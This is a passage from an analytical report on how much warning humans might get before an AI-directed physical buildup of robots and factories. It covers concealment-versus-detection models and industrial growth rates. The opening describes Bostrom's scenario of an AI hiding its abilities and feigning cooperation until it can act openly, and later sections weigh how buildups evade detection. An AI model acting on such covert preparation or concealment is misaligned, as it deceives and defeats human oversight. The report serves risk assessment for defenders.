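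The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more secretive takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, the AI first prepares covertly, hiding its abilities and pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Any physical preparations would resemble sneak-out, and a search for hidden facilities might expose them. The same search would not help with the buildup in *AI 2027*, where the AI hides only its aims.

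*AI 2027* is fiction and compares the exercise to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, so it is not evidence that events will go this way. But one coherent story is enough to show that the premise about visibility contains two claims: that outsiders can see a buildup, and that they can tell it is an attempt at something. The first may be true even if the second is false.

### Concealment against detection

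Some actors would have to hide what they were building, because others would stop them if they knew. Whether anybody noticed in time would depend on how fast the means of detection improved compared with the means of concealment. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, offer a model of that contest for secret nuclear programmes. They define a Relative Advantage Index:

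RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. (This D is not the detection time in the warning inequality.) Allison and Herzog score both in abstract points on a scale they chose. They start P at 20 and D at 50 to reflect the general view that detection has a comfortable lead, so the index starts at −30. A positive index favours the proliferator.

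They expect the two abilities to grow differently. P benefits from commercial progress in AI and manufacturing, so it rises along a smooth S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is in years and g sets the speed. D rises in steps because governments and agencies have tended to improve detection after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to an agreement giving the IAEA wider inspection powers in countries that accept it. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot" case, governments invest early, and D gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

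The chance of detecting a secret programme then depends on the gap:

Probability of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κ · RAI))

The constant κ is 0.4 with ordinary detectors and 0.6 with the moonshot. The chance never falls below 10 per cent, however good concealment becomes. Allison and Herzog assume that states attempt a secret programme at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. In a second version, they let that rate rise up to fourfold when the index strongly favours proliferators, on the theory that some states would become bolder.

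The model is run with three speeds of AI progress. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. The equations give the dates when concealment overtakes detection.

| AI progress and detection | P's initial doubling time | Concealment overtakes detection | Chance of an undetected programme | Chance if states become bolder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, ordinary | 3 years | Year 6.3 | 16% | 16% |
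| Limited, moonshot | 3 years | Year 10.3 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive, ordinary | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 23% | 30% |
| Disruptive, moonshot | 25 months | Year 7.2 | 12% | 12% |
| Transformative, ordinary | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 33% | 76% |
| Transformative, moonshot | 7 months | Year 1.4 | 32% | 59% |

The moonshot keeps detection ahead for four more years if AI progress is limited, but for only about four more months if it is transformative, because P has almost reached its ceiling by the time the second upgrade arrives. Allison and Herzog conclude that in a transformative world, governments would do better to restrict the technologies that help proliferators or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that when P is growing fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does.

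Much of this follows from the chosen numbers. The ceiling for P is 120, while D never exceeds 59 in the ordinary case or 82 with the moonshot, so concealment must eventually overtake detection in every scenario. The most encouraging result, a risk below 1 per cent, depends on a ten-year cutoff, which falls about four months before concealment overtakes detection.

The index also corresponds only loosely to real detection rates. Allison and Herzog chose κ to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions. But at today's assumed index of −30, the equation gives a detection probability above 99.99 per cent. It gives 90 per cent only when the lead has shrunk to about five points. Allison and Herzog also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equation gives a reduction of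 about 6 per cent.

The paper says that its model is meant to organise thinking rather than to predict, and that it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. The model estimates whether anybody detects a programme but not when, so it cannot supply a detection time for the warning inequality. It counts a programme as detected even if inspectors discover it the day before it succeeds, too late to respond.

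The model also covers AI only as a tool for human weapon designers, not AI that pursues its own goals. Allison and Herzog treat autonomous superintelligence as a different class of risk. Their idea that commercial technology improves smoothly while detection improves in jumps could still apply to hidden robots or factories. A large industrial buildup might be harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, since it needs enough land, power and materials for outsiders to notice. In that case the index would start below −30.

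But a low index would not be reassuring if the actor had no need to hide. The factories in *AI 2027* would score close to zero for concealment, and the index would show detection far ahead until the day of the attack. Allison and Herzog expect states that face strong detection to give up secret programmes and hedge within the law, for example by building small enrichment plants under safeguards. If an AI-directed actor reacted the same way, better detection of hidden factories would give it a reason to seek permission to build factories openly.

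## How fast physical capability could be built, and what that does to warning

Even without an agreed end point, analysts can ask how fast an AI-directed actor could build up its machines. An enrichment plant with a fixed number of centrifuges does the same amount of work every month. Robots and factories could build more of each other, so output would rise with their number. Assuming constant output, as for an enrichment plant, would therefore lead analysts to badly overestimate the time left.

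Suppose a plant starts with nothing and takes 48 months to produce the quantity needed. A stock of robots that starts at one-sixteenth of the quantity needed and doubles every year also takes 48 months.

| Share of the needed quantity reached | Time left, fixed plant | Time left, doubling stock |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 45 months | 48 months |
| A quarter | 36 months | 24 months |
| Half | 24 months | 12 months |
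| Three-quarters | 12 months | 5 months |

At half the needed quantity, the plant has half its time left, but the robots need only one more doubling, however long they have been multiplying. A stock of robots that had doubled every year for twenty years would reach the full quantity one year after the halfway mark.

### More output from the same workers

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how fast such growth could be. They work at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, and call the paper a rough research note. They expect the growth to begin after AI has taken over most mental work and to go through three stages: human labour directed by AI, robot factories that run without people, and nanotechnology, meaning extremely small machines that build things almost atom by atom.

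In the first stage, workers might wear phones so that AI could watch and listen to them and give advice as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold in this stage, rounding down from twelve, the product of three gains. Bringing most workers close to the level of the best would roughly double output, and running every organisation as well as the best ones would triple it. Moving office workers whose jobs AI had taken into manual work might double it again.

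The first gain is based on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. David Manheim, responding online to *The Industrial Explosion*, objected that this assumes workers' output is normally distributed. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying them could bring a much larger gain. Benjamin Todd, who has made his own estimates of robot production, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution, even when they try to measure output objectively.

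Total output probably would not grow tenfold, at least within the "few years" that the online summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests, because better instructions do not supply more steel or electricity. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double even if robots could do all the work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.) But even a smaller gain would shorten the warning. A tenfold increase equals 3.3 doublings, and it would come from people in existing factories, so an inspector counting robots would miss it.

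### The first doubling of the robots

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar measure speed by the time it takes to double the number of robots and other machines. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. They use two methods to estimate that the first doubling under full automation would take about a year, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it.

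The first compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a copy of itself in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the paper gives $2.6bn of value added and $5.4bn of physical capital, so a copy would take about two years. Davidson and Hadshar must mean trillions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts all private American plant, equipment and structures at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing could plausibly account for a fifth of that, or $5.4 trillion, but $5.4 billion would be only a five-thousandth. The error does not affect the two-year estimate, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures.

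They then adjust the two-year figure. The ratio leaves out the cost of human labour, and complex factories often take more than a year to build, so the real time could be longer. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think control by very capable AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If each robot cost $100,000, it would earn enough to buy another in five months.

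This estimate is too optimistic, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a manufacturer normally spreads that cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one year, each robot's price must include ten times as much of it. Building the factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive, and may not be possible. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI brings it back down to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first.

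The paper is inconsistent about how long the first doubling would take. The main text puts it on the order of a year, but the appendix concludes "a few years", partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The difference matters for warning because every later doubling starts from this figure.

Binder supports the shorter estimate with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that if machines replaced all human workers and the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If it reinvested only half, doubling would take 20 months.

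Binder's calculation is far more detailed than Davidson and Hadshar's because it follows the steel, power and machine tools that each industry needs. The two estimates agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both estimates depend on how much capital American industry uses to produce its output. Both also assume that AI and robots can already do every job. Vasco Grilo (2026), in a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

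### How much faster growth could become

A constant doubling time assumes that robots never get easier to make. In most industries, costs fall as cumulative production rises. If a robot becomes twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the stock doubles in half the time.

Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy cost data for robots, so they looked at other industries. For the economy as a whole, they use three doublings of production to halve cost. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, while some chemical, energy and agricultural products needed as many as ten. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

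Growth could also speed up without new inventions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months if producers adapted existing methods to cheap robot labour. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wore out sooner, and return to some older methods. Because robot workers would be cheap to add, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery.

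Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on the speed of growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest that complex machines could double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a good comparison. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder reaches a similar range through engineering. He designs a solar power system with parts that last one year instead of 25, and finds that the energy supply could double every ten days to a month. He expects that robots and chips might slow growth further because they need longer supply chains.

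Weekly doubling would probably come too late to matter. If the stock doubles yearly at first and its growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock, the stock has to grow about 140,000-fold before it doubles every week. An actor that needed a thousand times its original stock would have finished well before then. Weekly doubling is a more serious possibility if the growth rate doubles each time the stock does, because the stock would then have to grow only 52-fold. It is also a more serious possibility if AI designs much faster machines before the buildup starts.

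### Robots and weapons that people have actually built

The robot industry today is tiny compared with these projections. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. They doubt that this trend is a reliable guide, because production started from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Factories made far more of other kinds of robot in 2025: about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

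Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that converted car factories could be making about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes 90 million cars a year, weighing about 135 billion kilograms in total. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half of the industrial capacity can be converted, the same factories could make around 840 million robots a year. Without car factories, Todd thought, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years if production doubled every year. He guessed that superintelligent AI could make the process two to ten times faster than in past industries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, guessed in a comment on the article that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

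Comparing weights does not account for the parts that robots need and car factories do not make. Denain and Rivière counted parts instead. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. World output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that three years after an enormous rise in demand, factories could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and might be making 5 to 10 million, about a hundredth of Todd's figure. They leave out superintelligent planning and robots that build robots, so their estimate is probably too low for the later years of an AI-directed buildup. But a shortage of gears would slow the first year or two of even an AI-directed buildup.

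Wars provide another check, because governments at war have wanted as many complicated machines as possible and been willing to pay for them. The growth figures in the table are from Denain and Rivière, and the doubling times are derived from those figures.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the ramp | Doubling time during the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
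| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

The American figures show that a country can double its output of complicated machines in well under a year, and repeat this for several years, without AI. The United States did it by converting car plants and redirecting its economy, so the figures are not evidence that a whole industrial base can double that fast. The drone makers began in small workshops rather than proper factories and reached more than two million drones a year. World output still rose by only about a third each year, which suggests that a rapid buildup in one place may barely show in a global total.

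### Warning counted in doublings

A simple formula can turn these rates into warning. It is an illustration, not a published model. The detectable quantity is the size at which outsiders can first tell a buildup apart from ordinary activity, and the decisive quantity is the size at which it can no longer be stopped. If d is the doubling time and C is the confirmation delay, warning is

W = d · log₂(decisive quantity / detectable quantity) − C

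The logarithm counts the doublings between the two quantities. Suppose outsiders would notice a buildup of one million robots and sixteen million would be decisive. The ratio is 16, so there are four doublings between them.

If growth accelerates, each doubling is shorter than the one before. Let R be the ratio of the two quantities, d the doubling time at the moment of detection, and k the number of doublings it takes for the growth rate to double. Then

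W = d · (k / ln 2) · (1 − R^(−1/k)) − C

The table applies both formulas to the sixteenfold ratio.

| Growth after detection | Warning before confirmation | Warning after a three-month confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 48 months | 45 months |
| Starts at a yearly doubling, rate doubles every three doublings | 31 months | 28 months |
| Doubles every six months | 24 months | 21 months |
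| Doubles every month | 4 months | 1 month |
| Doubles every week | 4 weeks | None |

Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five doublings would put the second row anywhere from 16 to 37 months, before confirmation.

Waiting for confirmation is much more harmful when growth is fast. In three months, a stock that doubles every year grows by about a fifth, while one that doubles every month grows eightfold. Delay also hurts defenders who respond by building up their own industry. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, and the late defender would stay a quarter of the size as long as both kept doubling yearly.

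Nobody knows the decisive quantity, but the formula is less sensitive to it. If a stock keeps doubling at a steady rate, doubling the amount required adds only one doubling time, whereas a fixed plant starting from nothing would need twice as long. A millionfold disagreement about the decisive quantity therefore amounts to about 20 doublings, which would take about 20 years if the stock doubles every year and about 20 weeks if it doubles every week.

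When growth accelerates, detecting a buildup earlier adds more warning than making it harder to complete. In the 31-month example, doubling the decisive quantity adds about four months of warning, while halving the detectable quantity adds more than thirteen, because the earliest doublings are the slowest. This assumes that the same pattern of acceleration was already under way at the smaller quantity.

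Outsiders may not notice a large buildup early, especially while ordinary industry is growing quickly. Even open, legal production of humanoid robots is hard to count. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report's figure of more than 40,000.

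The highest count is about twice the lowest, so observers who relied on these figures could be one doubling behind, which is six months at the recent rate of growth. The counts differ this much even though the companies were trying to advertise their sales. A company that wanted to hide half of its output could do so without creating a larger discrepancy than the one that already exists.

### What could lengthen the warning

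Factories take time to build. Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory needs at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In the third part of his series, Binder shows why such delays matter more as growth speeds up. If a is the growth rate without any delay and τ is the time before new capital starts working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a · e^(−gτ)

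With a delay of half a year, a stock that would otherwise double every year takes about 16 months to double. One that would double every month takes 3.4 months, and one that would double every week takes more than eight weeks. In the sixteenfold example, the delay in the weekly case gives defenders about 34 weeks instead of 4. Weekly doubling is therefore credible only if the machines can also build their factories in days. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could put up industrial buildings in three to six months. The average delay would be about half the construction time, since builders add most of the materials along the way.

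Energy also limits how fast physical capability can be built, and new power stations and solar farms are hard to hide. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change from today's American economy to a fully automated one. In the model, energy production cannot double within the first two years, and with realistic construction delays the first doubling takes four to five years. The second takes about two more, because by then the economy makes far more of the equipment it needs to grow.

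But an actor that wants weapons does not have to double the whole economy. In the same model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. If that many robots would be decisive, slow growth in energy would give less protection than it seems to.

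Raw materials would probably matter even less in the first few doublings. Mining makes up about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Advanced chips are harder to judge. A commenter on the first part of the series argued that chip production might be the bottleneck, since it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder doubts this because chips are a small share of the capital required, but he concedes that his industry categories may be too broad to reveal such a bottleneck.

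Skill could cause the longest delays. When Cotra and Lee debated self-sufficient AI, Lee recalled visiting Starship, a company whose simple delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, and he could not say exactly why. He expects that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. A reader of Todd's article similarly estimated 20 years from laboratory to factory, because people still largely build precise machines with many joints by hand.

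Denain and Rivière are less worried about precision. Reducers must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, but unlike chips they do not need a clean room, and a surge in demand could plausibly raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. Lee suspected that Starship grew slowly partly because its profits were low. An actor with military aims would not need to make a profit, so Starship's growth may be a poor guide to how fast such an actor could expand. Still, money and urgency do not remove every delay. Even with huge government support during the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

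### What could shorten it

The delays in building new factories matter less if an actor can convert existing ones. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and there are many more examples from the Second World War. An AI-directed actor could plan the conversions before it showed any sign of wanting them.

Binder's model gives some reason to doubt how much this would help. When its imaginary planner could dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts, the first doubling of energy came at most a few months sooner. Much of the country's surplus capital is housing, which is of little use for making machines, and people need most of what the rest produces. But this result assumes that living standards must not fall. A government at war might accept much lower consumption, and an AI with no concern for people would have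 no reason to maintain their living standards.

Large existing stocks of machines are a more serious problem than converted factories. If the machines already in lawful use amount to a quarter of the decisive quantity, and outsiders would not become suspicious until the stock grew beyond that, only two doublings remain. If the stock doubles every year, warning falls from 48 months to 24, before subtracting the time needed for confirmation. If the lawful stock is already large enough, outsiders have no growth to detect, and warning depends on noticing who controls the machines.

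Most robots today would be of little use for this. Robot vacuum cleaners cannot build factories, and Denain and Rivière think most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work either. The 16 million drones made in 2025 are more worrying, since some kinds are already weapons. As useful robots spread, the gap between the number in use and the decisive number could shrink quickly. If the number in use doubled every six months and the decisive number stayed the same, a sixteenfold gap would close in two years without anyone starting a buildup.
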